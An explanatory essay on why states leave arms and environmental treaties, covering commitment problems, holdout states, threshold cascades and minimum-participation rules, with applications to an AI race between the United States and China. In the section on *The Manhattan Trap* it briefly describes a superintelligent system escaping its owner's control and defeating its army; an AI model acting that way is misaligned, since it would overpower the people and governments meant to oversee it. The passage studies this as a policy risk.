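A rising state has a reason to limit its growth if that growth will provoke an attack. In Chadefaux's basic model, states can trade the sources of power as well as the benefits, and no shift in power leads to war, however large or rapid it would have been without such trades. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid alarming the British. The United States and the Soviet Union used a treaty for a similar purpose in 1987, when they gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

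This remedy can fail when a third state is involved. Chadefaux considers a state, B, with a declining neighbor, C, on one side and another rival, A, on the other. B must give up some of its power to satisfy C, but this weakens B in bargaining with A. If the loss is large enough, B would rather fight C than reassure it. A treaty with a holdout can create the same difficulty. B may accept a limit for the sake of its partner C, but only if A, which accepts no limit, does not gain too much from it. Chadefaux's model leaves out alliances. C might solve the problem by promising to help B against A, if B could rely on that promise.

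*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the research blog Political Violence at a Glance, summarizes an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They start from the fact that states often choose to become stronger. If rivals can fully observe a military investment that takes time to strengthen a state, that state knows they could attack before it is ready, which deters it from investing. A preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the investing state is doing. For example, Iran describes its nuclear program as peaceful, but rivals can't rely on that because it would say the same if it wanted a bomb.

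The parties to a treaty could try to deter a holdout by threatening to leave as soon as it starts building what the treaty restricts. The holdout would then lose the benefit of their restraint. But the threat is weak if the holdout expects to stay ahead even after they leave, and it comes too late if the parties discover the program only when it is nearly finished.

It is hard to say how often this happens. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, a statistical study, explains that a test needs a measure of how much stronger leaders expected their adversaries to become, which observed power does not provide. The models show that a well-informed government could rationally act early, but not that fear of a shift in power was the reason in any particular case. A government that wants to leave a treaty for other reasons may find it convenient to cite a rising rival.

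### From war to treaty exit

Powell's condition applies to any act that lets one side secure a share, at some loss, before power shifts, including a coup or a law meant to bind the next government. Leaving a treaty resembles these acts in some ways, but it differs from war in how much is lost, what it secures, and whether a state can undo it.

Leaving a treaty destroys much less than war does, so a smaller shift in power should be enough to cause it. If leaving destroyed only 2 percent of what the states share, *d* would be 0.02, and a shift of three percentage points would break the bargain, since 0.03 × 0.98 is 0.0294, which is more than 0.02. If only these losses mattered, states should leave treaties early far more often than they start preventive wars.

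But a state that leaves a treaty gains much less than one that wins a war. In the models, the winner keeps everything permanently. A state that leaves an arms limit gains only the freedom to build more weapons, and its former partners may respond by doing the same. If they match it weapon for weapon, the balance of power is unchanged and all of them have paid for an arms race. A government that expects this response has good reason to stay, even when leaving seems to carry little penalty.

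A state can also reverse a withdrawal, unlike an attack, by revoking its notice or rejoining later. More importantly, a state that stays this year can usually still leave next year, so it has a reason to leave early only if waiting would hurt it. Suppose that a party expects a rival's new weapon to become dangerous in five years, needs three years to build a defense the treaty forbids, and must give one year's notice. It then has one year to decide. If the danger were only three years away, the party would already be a year late. Fear of acting too late may make a cautious government leave on weak evidence.

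The Ottawa Convention's rule on armed conflict can have a similar effect. It may keep a state in the treaty after a surprise attack, but prompt a state that expects an attack to leave earlier.

A party may also leave when power is not shifting. Powell describes a second route to war, in which a state can deter its enemy but finds the permanent cost of doing so unbearable. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. A party to an arms limit faces a milder version of this choice if it must pay every year for a costlier substitute for the weapon it gave up. It may decide the treaty is no longer worth the money, even though the holdout is no stronger than before.

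### A rival inside the treaty, and one outside

A state that fears a rival within the same treaty has at least the rival's promise to rely on. The rival may break that promise or withdraw once it is strong enough, but until then it is holding back. Leaving first puts this restraint at risk, so the state may do better to stay and ask for closer inspections.

A holdout is not bound by the treaty, so a party that leaves because of it does not free the holdout to do anything new. The party does lose some reputation, and its partners may stop restraining themselves, though this may matter little if they are friendly. Estonia, for example, had little reason to fear Finnish mines. Because the threatened party has less to lose by leaving, a holdout can put more strain on a treaty than an equally strong rival inside it.

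Leaving also does nothing to slow the holdout, so it helps only if the party can then catch up or defend itself. A country that leaves a mine ban can lay mines along its border without matching Russia's stockpile. But a country that leaves a limit on some advanced technology might be unable to close the holdout's lead, and would then have damaged its relations with its partners for no gain. A party therefore has reason to leave while the gap is still small, both because a wider gap would be dangerous and because leaving may soon be useless. Whether its partners then follow depends on how its departure affects their security.

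A party and a holdout have a commitment problem only if there is some bargain they would both like to make, and there often is one. A holdout that refuses to limit what it builds might still be willing to promise not to use its advantage against the parties. If the parties could believe that promise, they would have less need to leave.

### Can a state that is ahead in AI promise restraint?

Such a promise would be hardest to believe if the holdout's advantage could become overwhelming. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this case. It concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that commitment problems add to this risk more than hidden information does. In Fearon's terms such a war would be preventive, though the post calls it preemptive.

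*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries. Some writers expect powerful AI to give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage," the ability to get its way in every field and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure this is possible, but an adversary that believed in it might attack to stop the United States from gaining such an advantage. By restraint, they mean that the United States would not use the advantage to threaten another country's survival, even though it could.

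They see two main obstacles to making this promise believable. The gains from exploiting the advantage might be so large that no ordinary penalty would deter a government. And the people making the promise may be sincere but lose office, or change their minds once they have power.

In one model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and the adversary does not know which. The adversary first decides whether to attack. If it does not, the United States obtains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose that exploiting it is worth 100 to an aggressive government that has already spent 30 to prove its good intentions. The government ends up with 70 if it exploits the advantage and −30 if it does not, a difference of 100, so the payment does not affect its decision. An aggressive government would also be willing to pay the 30, since it has even more to gain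 than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack. The adversary therefore learns nothing from the payment.

A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its word does affect the decision, but in this example it would have to be at least 100. Damage to the government's reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated all the others would need their good opinion less. Losing a deposit held by a third party would be a more concrete penalty, and Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them. The deposit would have to be enormous, though, and a dominant country might take it back by force.

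A promise by the United States would be most convincing if the country had made itself unable to break it, for example by building only AI systems that could not help it overpower other countries. Its adversaries would then have to verify that it had no secret systems, and that the permitted ones were not helping to design forbidden systems or new weapons. An adversary might also disbelieve a government's promise because of what a private laboratory was doing. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as part of American state power.

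Patell and Guest conclude that if adversaries were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and intended to abuse it, making its restraint credible would take great political effort and probably new technology. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which adversaries are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. A combination of modest measures might then be enough, such as giving Congress more say over the use of force and adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the rules that AI models are trained to follow.

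Suppose that an adversary puts each of those three uncertainties at 50 percent, so that the combined chance of being overpowered is 12.5 percent. If being overpowered would do it 100 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 10, the expected harm from waiting is 12.5 units, and it attacks. If American reassurance lowers its estimate of hostile intent to 30 percent, the expected harm from waiting falls to 7.5 units, which is less than the harm from war, so it doesn't attack.

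The same reassurance might not keep that adversary in a treaty that limited its own AI. If it lost only 1 by leaving and reduced the remaining danger by a fifth, avoiding an expected loss of 1.5, it would leave. Because a state loses so much less by leaving a treaty than by going to war, a promise of restraint has to be far more convincing to keep it in a treaty than to prevent it from attacking.

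## When does one departure set off others?

A party that leaves a treaty because of a holdout becomes an outsider itself, so its former partners now face two states that the limit does not bind. Some partners will hardly care, but others may have stayed only because nearly everyone else did. If these parties leave too, and each departure gives another party a reason to go, the result is a cascade.

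One departure can give other parties a reason to leave. The departing state stops restraining itself, so the remaining parties get less in return for their own restraint. Its departure also makes leaving look less unusual, so the next government to leave can expect less criticism.

### Ten parties and one holdout

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied choices that depend on how many others have already made them, such as joining a riot or walking out of a boring lecture. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. A rioter's threshold reflects, among other things, the risk of arrest, which falls as the crowd grows. The equivalent for a treaty is a party's tolerance, the number of outsiders at which it leaves.

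Suppose a treaty has ten parties with tolerances of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and one capable state never joined.

1. The holdout is one outsider, so the party with a tolerance of 1 leaves.
2. That makes two outsiders, so the party with a tolerance of 2 leaves.
3. The process repeats until the last party faces ten outsiders, the holdout and nine former partners, and leaves as well.

One holdout has emptied the treaty, although nine of the ten parties would have put up with it if nobody else had left.

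If the third party's tolerance is 4 instead of 3, two parties still leave, which makes three outsiders. None of the remaining eight has a tolerance of 3, so the cascade stops and they stay. The average tolerance rises only from 5.5 to 5.6.

This treaty is safe only while the holdout's advantage doesn't grow. If it grows until each party will accept one outsider fewer, the eight remaining parties have tolerances of 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where a party leaves once the number of outsiders reaches its tolerance. There are already three outsiders, so two parties leave at once. That brings the number of outsiders to five, and the other six parties soon leave too.

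In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, and all of them end up rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, one person breaks a window while the other 99 look on. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter therefore warned against inferring what individuals want from what their group does. Likewise, we cannot infer from a wave of withdrawals that most parties were unhappy with a treaty, or from full membership that they are content. If all ten parties had a tolerance of 2, the treaty would look stable because a single holdout would move none of them, but after one departure the other nine would leave together.

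*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for a cascade to reach everyone. With ten parties and one holdout, at least *n* parties must have a tolerance of *n* or less, for every number *n* from 1 to 10. Raising the third party's tolerance breaks the condition at 3, because only two parties then have a tolerance of 3 or less. A government trying to judge whether its treaty is in danger therefore needs to know which parties are closest to leaving, and the average tolerance is of very little use.

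People do not follow their thresholds exactly, and Macy and Evtushenko examined how this affects cascades. A new government might leave a treaty for domestic reasons unrelated to the holdout. In the treaty that stopped at three outsiders, any such departure would make four, enough to restart the cascade and empty the treaty. In simulated groups of 100 with fixed thresholds, about a quarter of cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With a little randomness, all of them eventually reached everyone, because chance behavior restarted stalled cascades and never stopped one that would have finished without it.

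In groups of ten, the outcome was almost as hard to predict with the randomness as without it. Small groups are more likely to have wide gaps between their members' thresholds, and they have fewer members who might bridge a gap by chance. A treaty among a handful of major powers would be about this size, so even good information about its members might not show whether one departure would lead to others.

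The model crudely treats all outsiders alike. One great power's departure may matter more than those of five small states, and some governments watch only their neighbors. Several states may also leave at about the same time without influencing each other. For example, if the holdout's progress lowered every party's tolerance to 1, all ten would leave because of the holdout alone. Only evidence about timing and motives could distinguish such a common shock from a cascade.

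### Leaving because others are expected to leave

Granovetter's rioters react to what others have already done, but governments also try to predict what others will do. Suppose that in the treaty with tolerances from 1 to 10, withdrawal takes twelve months, and each party waits for the previous departure to take effect before giving notice. It then takes ten years for every party to leave. The most tolerant party can work out at the start that it will end up alone, and that it will start building the forbidden weapon nine years after the first party to leave. If the weapon takes years to build, the most tolerant party may prefer to give notice now, even though its present situation doesn't trouble it. If every party reasons this way, they will all have left after twelve months, and the holdout may have gained almost nothing by then.

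Beliefs can also end a treaty that a chain of departures would not have ended. The ten parties that each have a tolerance of 2 all stay if each expects the others to stay, but they all leave if each expects one other party to leave, and their departures then confirm what they expected. Bank runs work similarly, because even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound has reason to withdraw money if others are about to. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* recounts that Thomas Schelling's models of critical mass covered bank runs among many other cases. His main finding was that the same group can have several stable outcomes. A false rumor about one party's plans could move a treaty from one outcome to another.

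Parties may also abandon an agreement early because they know when it will end. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that repeatedly choose between an ordinary and an accelerated pace of AI development. Suppose accelerating is the better choice for each country in any single round, and both know how many rounds there will be. Both accelerate in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Since they expect this, restraint in the round before would gain them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. If neither country knows which round will be the last, each can be deterred from accelerating by the threat that the other will respond by accelerating permanently, provided both care enough about the future.

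The arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, would end this game. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Suppose a country that accelerates alone gains 5 if AGI arrives in this round but loses 1 if it does not, because rushed work earns less in the meantime. With a 10 percent chance of arrival, the country loses 0.4 on average by accelerating, so restraint is better. With a 50 percent chance, it gains 2 on average. Parties may therefore abandon a limit when they come to believe AGI is close, even if nobody has pulled ahead.

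### What the remaining parties get from staying

Whether one party's departure gives the others a reason to follow depends on what they would gain by staying without that party. Game theory describes three standard situations.

| | Does leaving pay while the others stay? | Does it pay once others have left? | What one departure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | It shows that fear of retaliation, the main thing holding the parties back, has failed |
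| Trust dilemma, or stag hunt | No | Yes | It gives the others a reason to leave that they did not have before |
| Public good | Yes | Yes, but those who remain may still do better together than if they all stopped | The leaver benefits from the others' efforts, and they may carry on |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two states would both be better off if neither built a weapon than if both did, but each does better by building it whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter waits for the stag if he trusts the others to do the same and otherwise goes after a rabbit.

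Suppose ten countries provide a public good by each spending 4 on cutting pollution, and each country's cut is worth 1 to every one of the ten. Every country receives 10, so it is 6 better off. If one leaves, it still receives 9 and spends nothing. The other nine also receive 9 but still spend 4, so they are 5 better off than if the whole effort were abandoned. Each of them could gain 3 by leaving, but it could have gained the same amount before the first country left. The departure makes the arrangement less fair and slightly less valuable, but it doesn't increase the others' incentive to leave.

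The threshold model best describes trust dilemmas, in which a party stays or leaves depending on how many others have left. A cascade needs a series of such parties. A party in a prisoner's dilemma has a tolerance of zero, because it would leave even if there were no outsiders, unless it feared retaliation. At the other extreme, a party that would keep to its limit whatever the others did has no breaking point.

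### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Those who want the United States to build superintelligence first often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States is better off building it whatever China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) rejects this conclusion but accepts two of the argument's premises: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

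Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state in the lead. Rivals whose nuclear weapons might soon no longer deter attacks would have the motive for preventive attack that Patell and Guest describe. The rivals might not attack if they could keep up by stealing the research, but then the lead would be worth little.

The leading state might also lose control of the system it built. Only very rapid progress would produce a decisive lead, and rapid progress leaves little time to learn how to control the system. A system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. Even if the owner stayed in control, a few people would hold overwhelming power at home, and American democracy might not survive that.

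A government that took these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected a rival to do so. Katzke and Futerman conclude that this is a trust dilemma, in which an agreement could last as long as each side trusted the other enough.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a table in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The table prints the payoffs for the mixed outcomes the wrong way round for a trust dilemma. Their argument requires that a state get 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, a treaty could survive rather weak inspections. Katzke and Futerman also expect inspections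 to work fairly well, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that are hard to hide.

Another of their examples points the other way. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead and a 20 percent chance that China will build the technology if it does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. It therefore goes ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build the technology. The two examples differ so much because a state that holds back alone does only slightly worse than in a race in the table, but loses everything in the second example. The second example is closer to the premise of a decisive advantage. Superintelligence may well be a trust dilemma, but if so, modest doubt about a partner could be enough to end a treaty.

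### How much danger makes restraint stable?

In several other models, too, the type of game depends on the size of the feared catastrophe. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives a rule for two evenly matched sides. If winning is worth *W* and catastrophe would do harm *D*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), and a stag hunt when it is above. This threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race does not change the threshold, but it does affect how much trust each side needs.

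Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method. In their single-round model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. Here *A* and *B* are the rewards for finishing first and second, *c* is the cost to both countries of the risks that acceleration creates, and *x* is the chance that a country finishes first if only its rival accelerates. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, the left side is 16. If the cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the cost is 20, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and both countries prefer restraint.

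In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies rather than two states, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. When AI capabilities run ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Racing is the only stable outcome when this risk is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

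### When governments disagree about the danger and the prize

These results assume, as Abraham and colleagues state, that both sides see the same danger and the same prize. In practice, one government may fear catastrophe while another does not.

Suppose that two governments both consider catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts its probability at 20 percent and the other at 2 percent. The worried government's estimate is above the 10 percent line, so it would keep a limit if its partner did. The unworried government's estimate is below the line, so it does better by building whatever its partner does. The worried government can foresee this, and if it would rather race than be left behind, it builds too. It will do so even if it only suspects that its partner is unworried. This is the ten-party cascade with just two parties, one with a tolerance of zero and the other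 with a tolerance of 1.

There is good evidence of such disagreement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share Katzke and Futerman's view that racing is against both countries' interests, but they describe governments that see it differently. President Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China, at least in public, does not appear to be racing for superintelligence. Many policymakers may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Opinion is also divided within the United States. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the leaders of several rival companies supported this. Rendall and colleagues warn that where judgments of safety differ, the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone.

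Experts also disagree about how much a country would gain by winning the race. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If that is right, a holdout's lead is less threatening, and parties can tolerate it for longer. But Fearon's argument also weakens the case for a trust dilemma, because a rival would have less reason to attack the leading project and a race would be less likely to end in war. The winner would still gain commercial and political influence, and a government that did not fear losing control of AI might think that worth leaving a treaty for.

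Even governments that agree about the danger may choose differently if one is well ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that a state that pauses may still finish first, though more slowly and safely. Suppose the winner gets everything, and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. With little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that the leader pauses whatever its rival does once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, but the trailing state keeps racing until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. Between those values, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion," the leader pauses while its rival tries to catch up, so, as with a public good, one side can leave without the other following.

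The trust dilemma fits a ban on superintelligence among governments that share a fear of it, but it fits most other limits on AI less well. Katzke and Futerman themselves doubt that arms control could work for AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. A rule that people must approve every use of a weapon, for example, might slow an army down without protecting it from any shared catastrophe, so each army could gain by dropping the rule whatever the others did. Joint safety research is closer to a public good, because a state that quit could still use the results that the others published. Rendall and colleagues think this kind of cooperation might succeed even if limits on development fail.

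A ban on superintelligence would therefore depend on governments' beliefs as well as on inspections. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a partner has no secret project, but they could not guarantee that its next government would fear superintelligence as much as the one that signed the ban did.

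## Can obligations depend on enough others taking part?

A state willing to observe a limit only if its partners do can try to write that condition into the treaty. Many treaties bind nobody until a minimum number of states, or certain named states, have ratified them. This minimum-participation threshold means the first states to join do not have to carry the burden alone. A few treaties end if too many parties leave, and some proposals would adjust each party's duties to what the others have done.

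Most of the theory comes from economists who study treaties on pollution, where each state's effort is a public good.

### How many states will join without a threshold?

An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) credits these two tests to Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues, who devised them in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties could achieve little if no outside authority can enforce them.

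Suppose that ten states can each cut emissions at a cost of 1, and that each cut gives every state a benefit of 0.3. No state will cut alone, because it would spend 1 to gain 0.3. Suppose also that states that sign an agreement do what is best for the signatories as a group. Three signatories together gain only 0.9 from each member's cut, so they won't cut. Four gain 1.2, so four is the smallest group that will.

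| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | (none) | 2.7 |

The group of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would stop cutting, and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.2 to 0. A fifth state would get 0.5 by joining but already gets 1.2 outside, so it stays out. The ten states together gain 8, compared with 20 if all ten cut.

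A model published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, lets countries choose how much to cut, as states usually can. Each of its ten identical countries earns 3,800 if there is no agreement. If two sign, they earn 4,000 each. A third earns 4,600 whether it joins them or not. A fourth would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the agreement stops at three members. This raises the ten countries' total from 38,000 to 57,200, which is about 12 percent of the possible gain, since full cooperation would bring the total to 200,000.

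In that model, the remaining members punish a departure by cutting less. They do so out of self-interest, which makes the punishment credible but also limits it. When many countries share a problem, one departure does each remaining member little harm, so they have little reason to respond strongly. Some versions produce large agreements, but only where full cooperation would benefit the countries very little. A long list of parties is therefore poor evidence that a treaty requires much of them.

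Differences between states can help if those that gain most pay the others to take part, although these payments, like the agreement itself, are promises that nobody can enforce. In *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, Singer and Musacchio (2010) simulated an agreement among 12 spacefaring nations to remove dead satellites from orbit. With payments that left no member better off outside, the most effective stable agreement had six members, the three that launched most and the three that launched least. It achieved 46 percent of what all 12 would have achieved together.

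### What a state expects after it leaves

These results depend on what a departing state expects the others to do. Most models assume that it expects the remaining members to stay, and they predict small agreements. Grabisch and colleagues also review models which assume that any departure would end the whole agreement, and in these full membership can last. Fear of collapse can therefore keep states in a treaty, as it does for the group of four. It does not deter a state that no longer cares whether the treaty survives, perhaps because a holdout has become too dangerous.

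Negotiators can also penalize leaving. In the ten-state example, a state that leaves any group larger than four saves 1 and loses 0.3, a net gain of 0.7. A penalty above 0.7 would therefore keep everyone in.

Grabisch and colleagues tested such a penalty on four countries, three of which are harmed by pollution. Without a penalty, only agreements between two of the harmed countries last. With all four in the agreement, the unharmed country gets 3.076 but could get 4.500 by leaving, so a penalty of at least 1.424 makes full membership stable.

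The penalty does not guarantee full membership. If two harmed countries join first, neither of the others wants to follow, and a penalty for leaving cannot change that. All four end up as members only if the unharmed country joins first, which has a 19 percent chance in the model. Even that figure may be too high, because a country in the model joins if it gains immediately, without considering the penalty it might later face. The insurance argument for exit clauses suggests that real governments would consider it.

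### Making every ratification necessary

A threshold affects the decision to join. Suppose the ten states agree that the treaty will bind nobody unless all ten ratify it. Each state is now pivotal, meaning that its choice decides the outcome. It gets 2 if it ratifies and 0 if it refuses, because refusal makes the deal fail. All ten should therefore ratify, even without payments or penalties.

The other states may not carry out the threat to drop the deal. If one state refuses, the other nine can each get 0 by giving up or 1.7 by going ahead without it. A state that expects them to go ahead will refuse and get 2.7. The nine might then adopt a threshold of nine, but one of them would be tempted to refuse for the same reason, and so on down to four. Only at a threshold of four would a refusal leave the remaining states with no reason to continue. If states can freely renegotiate a threshold,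 they may achieve no more with it than without it.

But the threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. Refusing brings 2.7 if the others go ahead and nothing if they do not, while ratifying brings 2. A state therefore gains by refusing only if it thinks the others are more than 74 percent likely to go ahead. Entry rules lower that chance by making it slow and awkward for the others to proceed. The nine would have to negotiate and ratify a new text, or agree to apply the old one provisionally, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows.

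Almost all environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Even states that don't intend to join agree to such rules. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, explain why with a three-stage game in which states first choose the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. The result is an agreement among some of the states, sustained by a threshold that every state accepted.

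The ten-state example shows why an outsider might vote for a threshold. A state that is sure it will stay out gets 1.2 if four others cut, but 2.7 if a threshold of nine brings in all the others. It would even prefer nine to ten, since a threshold of ten would force it to take part or lose everything. A state may therefore support a threshold without being willing to be bound by the treaty.

Thresholds may work better in combination with trade sanctions. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that if members restrict trade with outsiders, each state may want to join once enough others have. Suppose that every member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.12 and cost the member nothing. A state in a group of seven would save 0.7 by leaving but lose 0.72 in trade with the other six, so it stays. In a group of six, it would lose only 0.60, so it leaves.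 Without a threshold, the agreement could stay at four members. With a threshold of seven, it starts at a size where members want to stay and the other three states want to join.

### The test-ban treaty, Kyoto and the NPT

Real entry rules differ in whether they count states, name them, or weigh them by what they contribute to the problem.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Who could stop it from starting |
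|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test-ban treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Any one of the 44 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including industrialized states with at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | No single state, but the United States and Russia together |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, plus 40 others | Any one of the three |

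The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the strictest of these rules. It enters into force only after all 44 states on a list have ratified it. The list covers states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule ensures that no listed state can stay out while the others are bound, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty. India, one of the 44, had opposed the draft. The UN General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty still could not enter into force without India's ratification.

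As of December 2025, eight of the named states, including the United States and China, had never ratified the CTBT, and Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. Supporters have held fourteen conferences since 1999 to encourage the missing states to ratify, but these cannot waive the rule that every named state must ratify before the treaty takes effect.

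The ten-state example assumes that every state prefers full participation to no deal. If one of the ten gained nothing from the others' cuts, it would refuse to pay 1. With a threshold of ten, the agreement would then not take effect, and the other nine would each miss out on a gain of 1.7. The test-ban treaty has a similar weakness, since a state that wants to keep the option of testing loses nothing by not ratifying.

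Even so, states have mostly observed the ban. North Korea is the only country to have conducted a nuclear test explosion this century, and the treaty's monitoring network is more than 90 percent complete. The Arms Control Association argues that all 187 signatories already have an interim duty not to test. But the parties cannot demand on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force, and very small explosions are hard to detect without them. The interim duty may also weaken with time, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties preserves it for states that have ratified only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed." After three decades, such a state could argue that the delay has released it from the duty.

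Kyoto's rule gave no single state a veto at the outset, but one state's refusal could give another state a veto. The United States accounted for about 36 percent of the emissions that counted, and Russia for about 17 percent. When the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining industrialized states still accounted for about 64 percent. Without Russia they would have had less than 47 percent, which was not enough for the protocol to take effect, so Russia could now decide whether it did.

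Russia used this position to bargain. In May 2004 the European Union accepted terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified it that November, and it entered into force in February 2005. Russia could easily meet its target because its emissions had fallen sharply when Soviet industry collapsed. In 2000, Barrett had criticized Kyoto's negotiators for concentrating on targets and timetables instead of participation and enforcement. He warned that if few states took part, the agreement might never take effect, or might achieve less than expected.

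The NPT's entry-into-force rule named only three governments, all of which wanted the treaty. The treaty took effect in March 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature, without having to wait for France and China, which joined only in 1992, or for India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined. Under a rule like the test-ban treaty's, it might still not be in force. The parties got a working treaty quickly, but some nuclear-armed states remained outside it.

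### If the number of parties later falls

An entry threshold normally stops mattering once a treaty is in force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the treaty can continue with fewer parties than the threshold unless its text says otherwise. In the ten-state example, a threshold could therefore secure all ten ratifications without giving any state a reason to stay. A state could ratify to bring the treaty into force and then withdraw, raising its gain from 2 to 2.7.

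The Genocide Convention of 1948 is an exception to the usual rule. It needed 20 ratifications to enter into force, and under Article XV it ends if withdrawals leave it with fewer than 16 parties. It has more than 150 parties, so the clause has never come close to taking effect. Even if the convention ended, genocide would remain illegal under customary law. Customary law usually doesn't impose the limits found in arms treaties, so a similar clause in one of those treaties could release every party from its obligations at once.

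Suppose the ten states agree that their treaty will end if membership falls below eight. The first two states to leave each gain 0.7. A third would end the treaty by leaving and fall from 1.4 to 0, so it stays. The floor keeps eight members in, provided they believe the treaty would really end. The earlier objection applies too, because seven states could each gain 1.1 by making a new agreement among themselves.

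A floor does more harm when a state leaves because it has to. Suppose a holdout's progress forces one of the eight remaining members out, whatever happens to the treaty. Without a floor, the other seven could continue and gain 1.1 each, but a floor of eight would end their obligations and force them to negotiate a new treaty while a rival is gaining ground. A floor is therefore better suited to treaties that parties are tempted to leave for convenience than to those they may leave out of fear.

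A treaty can also have a minimum membership that nobody wrote into it. The agreement in the example with trade sanctions needs seven members to hold together, though they might never realize it. With ten members, all would want to stay. If four left for outside reasons, the remaining six could no longer impose enough loss on a leaver, so two more would go and the agreement would settle at four.

Both the Genocide Convention's clause and Article 55 refer only to the number of parties. Sixteen small states would be enough to keep the convention in force. An arms limit can lose its value when one major power leaves, even if a hundred other states remain, and a minimum based on military or industrial capacity would account for that better than a minimum number of parties.

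### Duties that change with other states' performance

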